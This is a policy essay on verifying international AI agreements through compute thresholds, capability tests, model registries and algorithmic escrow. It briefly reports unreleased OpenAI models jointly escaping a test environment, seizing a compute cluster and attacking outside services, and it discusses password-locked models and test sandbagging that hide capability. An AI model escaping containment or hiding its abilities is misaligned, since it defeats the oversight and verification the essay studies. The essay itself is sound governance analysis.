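# Monitoring AI capabilities directly instead of counting chips

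## What counting chips shows and what it misses

Verification is how one party to an international agreement confirms that another is complying. Most proposals for agreements about artificial intelligence would verify compliance through *compute*, meaning the computation used to train or run an AI system, or the chips that supply it. The parties set a *compute threshold*, a limit or reporting line stated as an amount of training computation, and look for signs that somebody has crossed it. The *inspected state* must show that it complies, and the *inspecting state* checks. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both. Governments fear what a finished model can do rather than the compute itself, so some researchers would add a *capability threshold*, a line stated as performance on an agreed test. Compute is used as a proxy for capability because it is much easier to measure, but the relation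 between the two changes every year.

Training a language model means feeding it text and adjusting its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the text well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A standard approximation, used in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights that reads 4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). This first stage is called *pretraining*. The second stage is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models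 to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

### Why inspectors can count chips and not code

A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. The chips sit in large buildings, draw a lot of power and come from very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that one company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. An inspecting state can therefore count the chips, and a supplier can withhold them.

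Counting chips misses improvements in training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, points out that the know-how behind AI progress is held in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that it can leak through a chat or a glimpse of a screen. The study is about theft, but the same facts make methods hard for an inspector to track. A developer can install a better training method on chips the inspector has already counted without visibly changing the building.

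Compute monitoring starts with an inventory of AI chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a threshold, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory onward. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to advanced AI, describes the site visits. Inspectors would count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties.

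Knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are being used for, because most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one. To check, inspectors would re-run a sample of the work recorded in data centers' logs, using hardware that both sides trust. They could also monitor power draw and network traffic, which is less precise but reveals less about the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chips themselves occasionally save snapshots of the model's weights as evidence.

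Experts disagree about how much of this could work between hostile states. MIRI thinks in-person inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. The UN board reports that expert estimates for building checks into the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

The best argument for monitoring compute is that a large training run is visible before the model is finished. Under one scheme that the UN board describes, developers would notify a government or an international body before training begins, and the companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. Any objection would then come before there is a dangerous model to copy or use.

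Counting chips is far less useful once the model exists. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few, in a single cluster, to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. A state that deleted such a model could probably never convince its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Testing capabilities, however, requires a model that is at least partly trained.

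Even a perfect chip count doesn't show what a model is for or how capable it is. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An inspector can learn the size of a training run from the count, but has to infer the model's capability from that size, and the inference depends on the training methods used.

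### Algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that give the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same computation. The term usually includes better training data, which matters a great deal. Algorithmic progress takes several forms, and a compute threshold handles them differently.

More efficient training lets a run reach a given performance with fewer operations, through a better model design or cleaner text.

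Better post-training makes a pretrained model more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

When a model reasons for longer to answer a question, it uses the extra computation after training, so a limit on training computation doesn't cover it. Barnett argues that this is less of a problem if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a lot of computation, because only large clusters could supply it and inspectors would already be watching those.

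Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting includes only the student's training run, not the teacher's. Distillation is mainly a way of catching up, since it doesn't give the student capabilities that no one has yet developed. But a state under a compute limit might well have access to a strong foreign model to learn from.

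### How fast a threshold erodes

The most familiar estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and the amount of training text, and added terms that let each weight and each token count for more each year. In their fit, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

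Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and an agreement sets its limit there. If the compute required halves every eight months, it will be 10^25 × 2^(−t/8) FLOP after *t* months. That is 1.25×10^24 FLOP after two years and 4.4×10^23 after three, less than a twentieth of the limit. After three years, a state that keeps to the limit can train a model that would have taken about 2.3×10^26 FLOP with the methods it had at the start.

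This study's 95% interval for the halving time runs from around 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed after two years could be anywhere from about 3.6×10^23 to 3×10^24 FLOP.

Barnett describes two problems. Inside monitored data centers, the threshold has to come down, or permitted runs will produce forbidden models. Outside them, clusters that were once too small to track become large enough to matter. Scher and Thiergart (2025) illustrate the second problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s (a data-center AI chip) in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough.

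The eight-month figure covers pretraining only, and its data stop in 2023. Most later estimates are faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Its main approach gives a gain of about 6× a year. Epoch AI's review, which also tries to account for post-training, gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the successive models that reached that level with the least compute so far, then averages the lines using subjective weights. The table applies each central figure to the example above.

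| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for fixed capability | Halving time | What 10^25 FLOP becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | 8 months | 1.25×10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6× | 4.6 months | 2.8×10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | about 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0×10^23 |
| MIRI, high estimate | about 60× | 2 months | 2.8×10^21 |

Any single row is weak evidence, because developers often don't publish their training compute, benchmarks saturate too quickly to support long trends, and some of the fitted lines are based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one line that implied progress of 30,000× a year. It also acknowledges in its review that the 2024 estimate assumed every laboratory had equally good methods, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower after correcting for this.

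MIRI's figure measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls once some developer has reached it. That is the right rate for an agreement to use if a dangerous model already exists and others are trying to match it. If the agreement stops everyone short of the danger point, nobody will have built a dangerous model that others could distill from, and the relevant rate is probably lower.

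Experiments give another reason to doubt that one number fits all cases. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. At small scale, even after adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than 100× of the 22,000× efficiency gain that earlier work estimated for 2012–2023. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer used in today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data.

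If this result is right, someone cheating with a small hidden cluster gains much less from progress than the headline rates suggest. That is reassuring for those who rely on counting chips, but the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, from tiny training runs up to 10^23 FLOP.

Data may not follow the same pattern. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found efficiency gains of 12.0× from better data and 3.7× from better model recipes. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 44× over six years, or a little under 2× a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold in the example.

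Disclosures by leading laboratories in 2026 suggest that the problem already exists. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released this year, including those that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't measure efficiency, because the paper's chart plots loss against release date, and larger training runs would lower the loss just as better methods would.

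Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is the price of running a model, and it is easy to confuse with the earlier figures. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

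Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also push that price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found a yearly fall of 5× to 10×, attributes only about 3× to algorithms after isolating open models and dividing out the decline in hardware prices. The price can even fall while training compute rises. Developers can train a small model for far longer than efficient training requires, because a small model is cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute yields roughly a tenfold saving when the model is used. A developer making that trade would lower the price while moving closer to the compute threshold, so the 13-fold figure should not be used in the erosion formula.

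### Four ways of looking at the model itself

A compute threshold therefore needs regular revision, and revising it requires knowing what capabilities current methods can produce with a given number of operations. Chip counts don't provide this information. Researchers have proposed four ways to supplement chip counts by examining the models or how developers made them.

A *capability evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, would show whether a model has reached an agreed danger level. A *model registry* would list only the models a state declares, each with some key facts and a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if the file changes. An audit of the *training record*, meaning the code, data, settings and saved intermediate weights, would show how a developer made a model, including any methods that reduced the computing needed. Inspecting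 the weights would show exactly which model a state holds, but less about what the model can do, because the UN board judges current techniques for understanding how AI systems work internally to be inadequate for verification.

Whether any of these methods is worth having depends on how intrusive it is, how easily the inspected state could game it, and whether states that distrust each other could run it at all. A training record contains the methods a rival would most like to steal, and a copy of the weights is the model itself. The inspected state could game a test by presenting a weaker model than the one it uses. A company that cheats its own regulator risks fines and prosecution under domestic law, but between rival states, the inspected party may own the model, the chips and the building where the test takes place.

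## Choosing a capability measure and setting a limit

Before two states can test each other's models, they have to agree on what to measure and what happens when a model reaches a given score. A score can serve as an early warning to both governments that a danger is getting closer, without obliging either to act. It can trigger a closer inspection of the model, or it can be a cap above which no state may build or keep a model.

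A cap needs a much better measure than a warning system does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests attaching light, provisional requirements to crude measures and reserving burdensome, definitive ones for measures that track risk closely. The paper is about domestic regulation, but the same reasoning applies to an agreement between states. A false alarm in a warning system wastes some officials' time. Under a cap, a false alarm could force a state to give up a valuable model, and a missed alarm could let through a system the agreement was supposed to prevent.

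Using test scores to enforce a cap also changes the direction in which they are likely to err. Companies competing for customers want high scores and may train their models on material close to the test, while a state under a cap wants low scores. A model can perform below its ability on a test but not above it, so its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

In 2026 IFP, a US think tank, proposed a conditional rule for AI systems that do AI research. The rule falls somewhere between a trigger and a cap. The government would draw a line in advance by specifying which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company crossed the line, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips toward safety work, or toward spreading existing AI through the economy. IFP hopes a concrete line would make it easier for people to compromise when they disagree about how far automation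 will go, since someone who expects nobody to reach the line loses little by accepting it. Rival states may find it harder to compromise, because the leading state would expect to reach the line first.

### General benchmarks

A good measure for an agreement tracks the capability that governments fear, is hard to train for, stays informative as models improve, and is acceptable to both sides. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

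General benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are cheap to run and easy for both sides to inspect. But they quickly become *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so close to the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Phan and colleagues designed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, to last longer than its predecessors. In their January 2025 paper, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model had tools, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, models went from failing almost all of the exam to answering most of it in 22 months, and states could easily spend longer than that negotiating a treaty.

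The common scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks postpones the problem of saturation, because new tests can be added as old ones saturate. It would work well for early warning. But a score of 150 doesn't correspond to any particular danger that a government fears, so there is no natural place to set a cap.

Publishing a benchmark's questions makes the benchmark easier to accept, because the inspected state can check that the test is fair, but also easier to train for than if the questions stayed secret. As a compromise, each side could write half the questions and give the other a cryptographic hash of its file beforehand, so that any later change could be detected.

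Countries can build on some shared scientific work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in units that are easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. The model may finish much faster.

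The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 100-hour task about 21% of the time.

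An agreement has to specify a success rate as well as a task length. Suppose it aims to prevent an AI attack on a computer network that would take an expert 100 hours. If the attacker can try repeatedly without getting caught, succeeding one time in five is enough. A 100-hour cap on the 50% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) would then come too late, because a model could reach that one-in-five rate while still under the cap.

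The time horizon is most informative about work with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning.

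AI models may complete much longer tasks on tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times what OpenAI found on its own internal work and 41 times what Google found on its own. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). These ratios shouldn't be used as conversion factors, because the tasks differ and Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. Still, a model that reached a 100-hour limit on METR's test could not necessarily do 100-hour tasks in other work a government might care about. The measure probably tracks hacking better than the ability to run a research program, because a break-in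 either works or doesn't.

Time horizons have a saturation problem too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An inspector could not enforce a 20-hour cap with that estimate, because the model's true horizon could plausibly be above or below the cap.

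Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that it would cost upwards of a million dollars to have two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours. With 100-hour tasks, the same exercise would take 10,000 hours of work and cost over three million dollars at the same hourly rate. That is too expensive for an academic group but trivial for two governments, which would probably struggle more to find enough specialists whom both sides trusted.

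### Tests of biological and cyber capability

Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break into computers are the capability measures closest to the actual harms. Companies already use them to decide when to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Acting on an inconclusive result is easier for a company choosing its own precautions than for a state demanding them of a rival.

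These tests can saturate as well. IFP cites research in which current models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Once a model beats the experts who wrote the answers, a higher score is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become.

Getting both states to accept a test is the harder problem. A realistic biology test may contain information that neither state wants to give the other. A good hacking test might rely on software flaws that an intelligence agency is keeping secret for its own use. Governments may also resist a cap on offensive cyber capability because they want it as a weapon for themselves.

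A cyber limit has to cover models still in development. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. An agreement that tested models only at release would have missed these models.

### Measures of automated AI research

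AI systems that do AI research are a special concern because they could speed up progress in every other capability, including the algorithmic progress that makes compute thresholds less effective. Measuring this ability might give earlier warning than testing for the dangerous capabilities themselves, but it is the least standardized of the candidate measures.

METR ran trials in which it gave developers tasks, randomly allowed or forbade AI help, and compared how long they took. It says in its *Progress Report* that this method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld work they expected AI to speed up, so the results probably understated how much AI sped up work. Others now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret.

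Another approach is to assess progress from inside a developer, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did with extensive access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research, though with wide uncertainty.

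That result would make a useful warning, but the interval is too wide for setting a cap. Rivals would also find it hard to give each other the access METR had. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. A developer would worry most about a rival state seeing that evidence, but without it the rival would have to take the conclusions on trust.

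### A worked example with a 100-hour cap

Suppose two states accept the time horizon despite its faults and set a cap at 100 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The time until a model reaches the cap is then

3.6 × log₂(100/27) ≈ 6.8 months

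A yearly test would come too late. At this rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in 12 months, so a model tested at 27 hours could have a successor at 270 hours by the next inspection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a slower rate for 2019 to 2025, with the horizon doubling every seven months. At that rate, the states would have had about 13 months.

To stay within the cap, the states need to act at a lower threshold. If stopping development could take up to d months after a model crosses that threshold, the threshold must be 100 × 2^(−d/3.6) hours or below. This delay includes the wait for the next test and the time governments take to respond.

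| Longest delay before action takes effect | Trigger needed, doubling every 3.6 months | Trigger needed, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82 hours | 91 hours |
| 3 months | 56 hours | 74 hours |
| 6 months | 31 hours | 55 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 30 hours |

With quarterly tests and three months to agree on a response, the trigger would have to be set at about 31 hours, which public models would reach within a month. Yearly tests would require a lower trigger, which models have already passed.

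These figures are based on a smooth trend, but horizons rise in jumps as new models are released. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. The estimated horizon rose by a factor of about 2.4 in that one release. A similar jump would take a model from 42 hours to the cap. Testing models during training would catch such a jump better than testing on fixed dates.

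The 27-hour starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The starting point could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, which would put the cap between two and a half and 11 months away.

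The trend might slow under an agreement, since it reflects growing compute as well as better methods, and the states might also be limiting chips. But negotiators shouldn't count on this when they choose the trigger, because if the trend doesn't slow, they will find out after a model has passed the cap.

### Should compute still come first?

Despite these difficulties, almost nobody in the debate recommends relying on a compute threshold alone. Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for testing, and then use capability thresholds to determine what safeguards a developer needs. They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect.

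Their case for compute is largely practical. They argue that it gives early notice and that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. They also argue that it is harder to game, which is a serious objection to relying on capability tests alone. Using less compute with the same methods makes a model weaker, but a developer may be able to lower a benchmark score while leaving the model about as capable as before.

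Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which only have to be good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar position, accepting many of the criticisms but defending thresholds as an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

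Hooker's objection has grown stronger since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added only about 1% more compute. Bengio and colleagues now report that capability gains increasingly come from what happens after pretraining.

Training thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in this computation is equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation per task would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7×4), or nearly 10^27 FLOP. The rule has limits because many techniques stop helping beyond some point, though Ord notes that developers were quickly raising those limits.

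Capability thresholds also have this problem. If inspectors test a model with a hundredth of the computation per task that its owner could use, Ord's rule implies that it will perform like a model trained with 25 times less compute. The extra computation helps most on long tasks with checkable answers, which are the tasks in METR's measure. A limit therefore has to state how much computation the model gets during the test.

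A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A domestic regulator might raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable. States trying to prevent a dangerous model can't safely raise it if better methods are making smaller training runs more dangerous.

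In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating frontier AI companies instead of individual models. A government could identify these companies by their spending on AI research and development. The rules would cover internal research and unreleased systems, and companies couldn't escape them by training a model slightly below a regulatory threshold. This approach suits a government that can demand a company's financial accounts. A rival government can't easily do that, and a state program could hide its spending in a military budget. Between states, a list of each side's main developers would be more useful for deciding where to look than what to forbid.

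The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on compute as a first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient alone. This seems right for rival states, provided that the threshold is lowered as methods improve and there is some way to cover a dangerous model that falls below it.

### How the EU combines compute and capability

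The European Union's AI Act already has such a route. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risks.

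The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for this decision, which include the number of weights, the training data and compute, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

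Under the Act's timetable, the duties on these developers began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. The Commission may change the compute threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve. A treaty would need a similar mechanism for updates, because renegotiating the text every time methods improved would be too slow.

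However, the EU's definition of capability would make a poor cap. It compares models with the current frontier, so it never saturates, but the standard rises as the frontier advances. A model that was among the most advanced last year could fall outside the definition this year and be just as dangerous. This is tolerable when the 10^25 FLOP threshold still covers most large models and the consequence is more scrutiny. But an agreement meant to keep every state below a dangerous level of capability needs to fix that level, even if the tests for it have to change.

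The designation power also depends on an authority that both the regulator and the company recognize. Rival states have no equivalent of the Commission above them, so their agreement would have to specify who can demand a test of a model below the compute threshold and what evidence they would need.

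## Registering models with a foreign or international body

An inspecting state can demand a test of a particular model only if it knows the model exists and can recognize it later. A model registry would help with both, at least for the models a state declares. It is the least intrusive of the four checks because the inspected state hands over only a description of each model.

The most detailed proposal, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), is for each government to keep a national registry of its most advanced models. The proposal leaves out licensing because McKernon and colleagues considered safety standards too immature to enforce. Countries could follow common standards and recognize each other's entries, and might eventually share a single registry.

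### What an entry would contain

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a shorter entry for agreements between states. It could include the model's fingerprint, its developer, the tests run on it and their results, and the total compute used in training, including the compute used for any earlier models that served as inputs. McKernon and colleagues would add the number of weights, the amount and source of the training data, an outline of the model's design and the security measures protecting it.

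The fingerprint ties the entry to an actual file. A standard hash function turns a weights file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Anyone with the file can recompute the code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the weights, so a state can give a rival the fingerprint without giving away the model. The other facts in the entry are only claims, and a developer could put a genuine fingerprint next to a false compute figure. Even so, the entry commits the state to a specific statement that inspectors can later compare with other evidence.

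Counting the compute of parent models prevents a state from using distillation to get under a compute limit. Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and a state uses 3×10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that took 2×10^26 FLOP. The small model's own training is well under the limit, but adding its parent's compute brings the total to 2.03×10^26 FLOP, about 20 times the limit.

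This is harder when the parent is foreign. The developer may not know how much compute a rival used to train the parent model, and if it copied the parent's outputs without permission, it has a reason not to mention the parent.

### Which models to register, and when

McKernon and colleagues give an example in which a model qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data, or 10^12 weights active while it runs. The compute threshold drops to 10^23 FLOP for models that were trained mainly on data about hazardous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that are shown to make work in those fields easier. They chose the figures to exclude every model deployed before 2024 and include the next generation, and they expected to keep revising them. The 10^26 FLOP threshold would already miss most of this year's Claude models.

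They would prefer to use capability tests once those are good enough. But if registration depends on capability, developers have to test a model to find out whether they must register it, and a state that wants to hide a model can report a low score. Developer size is a simple criterion to apply domestically, but it is useless for a military laboratory, which has no revenue.

Since registering a model takes so little effort, rival states could set a low compute threshold and register more models. Even the 165 models projected to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 would make a small database.

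When to require registration is a harder choice. Registering a model before training gives rival states time to object, but there are no finished weights to fingerprint and the compute figure is only a plan. McKernon and colleagues would require registration just before public release, because the information is more reliable by then and developers don't have to register experiments they never release. They acknowledge that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if developers lose control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. They also point out that US regulators require companies to register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture.

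Rival states would need to register models before release, because a government may never release the models its rivals fear most. A state could file each entry in stages, giving the planned compute and parent models before training, then adding the model's fingerprint and test results before anyone uses it internally.

### When an update becomes a new model

Developers usually keep changing a model after training it. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 as a family of eight language models, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty by 2024. They suggest registering models in families. The developer would file a full entry for the most capable version and list the others by name. It would file another full entry when a new version exceeded the most capable one by, for example, 20% in size, compute, training data or the score on a test of dangerous capability. A model released more than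 two years after the family's registration would have to be registered in a new family, to allow for algorithmic progress.

To see how much depends on the exact rule, suppose a state registers a model that was trained with 10^26 FLOP and has a time horizon of 27 hours. The developer then *fine-tunes* the model (trains it further) twenty times. Each round takes 3×10^24 FLOP and lengthens the horizon by 5%. By the end, total compute has risen to 1.6×10^26 FLOP and the horizon to about 72 hours (27 × 1.05^20).

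| When the developer must file a new full entry | Rounds that require one | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| The fingerprint changes | All of them | 20 |
| Compute is at least 20% above the last full entry | 7 and 16 | 2 |
| Time horizon is at least 20% above the last full entry | 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 | 5 |
| Either figure is at least 20% above the previous version | None | 0 |

The bottom row shows a loophole that careless drafting could easily create. If the rules compare each version only with the one before it, a developer can go from 27 hours to 72 in small steps without filing a new entry.

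The compute rule doesn't require a new entry until round 7, when the horizon is already about 38 hours. Even the capability rule is a little late. In the earlier example of a 100-hour cap with quarterly tests, the states had to act at 31 hours, and this model passes that point at round 3. The capability rule also requires someone to test every version.

Requiring a full entry for every new fingerprint would catch all these changes, but also many harmless ones, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper chips. An honest state would keep producing mismatches, and inspectors would learn to ignore them.

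It would be better to list every version but test only some. The developer would log each version's fingerprint, its parent's fingerprint and the compute added, which in this example means twenty short lines. A new test would be due once the total change since the last tested version passed a set amount, or whenever the fine-tuning targeted a dangerous field, however little compute it took. An inspector who found version 13 could then use the log to trace it back to the last tested version.

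### Who could read an entry

Total compute and test results are more sensitive together than separately, because a rival that sees both for a series of models can work out how efficient the developer's methods are and how quickly they are improving. The parties need this information to revise a compute threshold, but it is also among the things each side would most like to keep secret.

McKernon and colleagues recommend that registries be "pragmatically confidential and secure", which is easier when only the developer's own government can read them. Harack and colleagues do not specify where an international registry would be kept or how it would work.

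Each state could keep its full entries at home and give its rival only a fingerprint of each entry, as the two sides could do with secret test questions. It would reveal an entry only if a dispute arose. Each entry would include a long random number so that the rival could not work out the contents by guessing likely figures. Because the rival would otherwise learn nothing from the registry before a dispute, the fingerprints of the models themselves would have to be readable from the start.

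### Registering training algorithms

Harack and colleagues also consider registering the algorithms used in training, because a developer can use them to hide what a model can do. For example, training code could produce a model that performs poorly unless the user supplies a password. A registry entry could contain only a fingerprint of the code and its owner's name. A domestic agency with full access to the code would decide whether the code complied with the agreement and publish its judgment before a developer used the code in a large training run.

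A rival has little reason to trust an agency that works for the inspected state. Harack and colleagues claim only that the arrangement makes cheating slightly less attractive, because exposure would discredit the agency as well as the developer. The agreement could also subject registered code to tests that inspectors develop later, so a developer that cheated would risk being caught by tests that didn't exist when it registered the code.

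They suggest going further with *algorithmic escrow*, which would require a state to publish registered code after a delay. The delay might last a few years, or until open models catch up. Because the state filed a fingerprint of the code at the start, it can't substitute more innocuous code later. By the time the code is published, the methods are worth less to a rival, but inspectors can still check whether the agency's judgment was honest.

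The delay makes this arrangement acceptable, but it also weakens the safeguard. At the recent rate METR has measured, time horizons would double ten times in three years, so inspectors could discover a violation long after it mattered. Harack and colleagues suggest that larger training runs might have to reveal their algorithms sooner, perhaps even before training ends. Early disclosure would be most useful for those runs, but a state would also be least willing to expose them.

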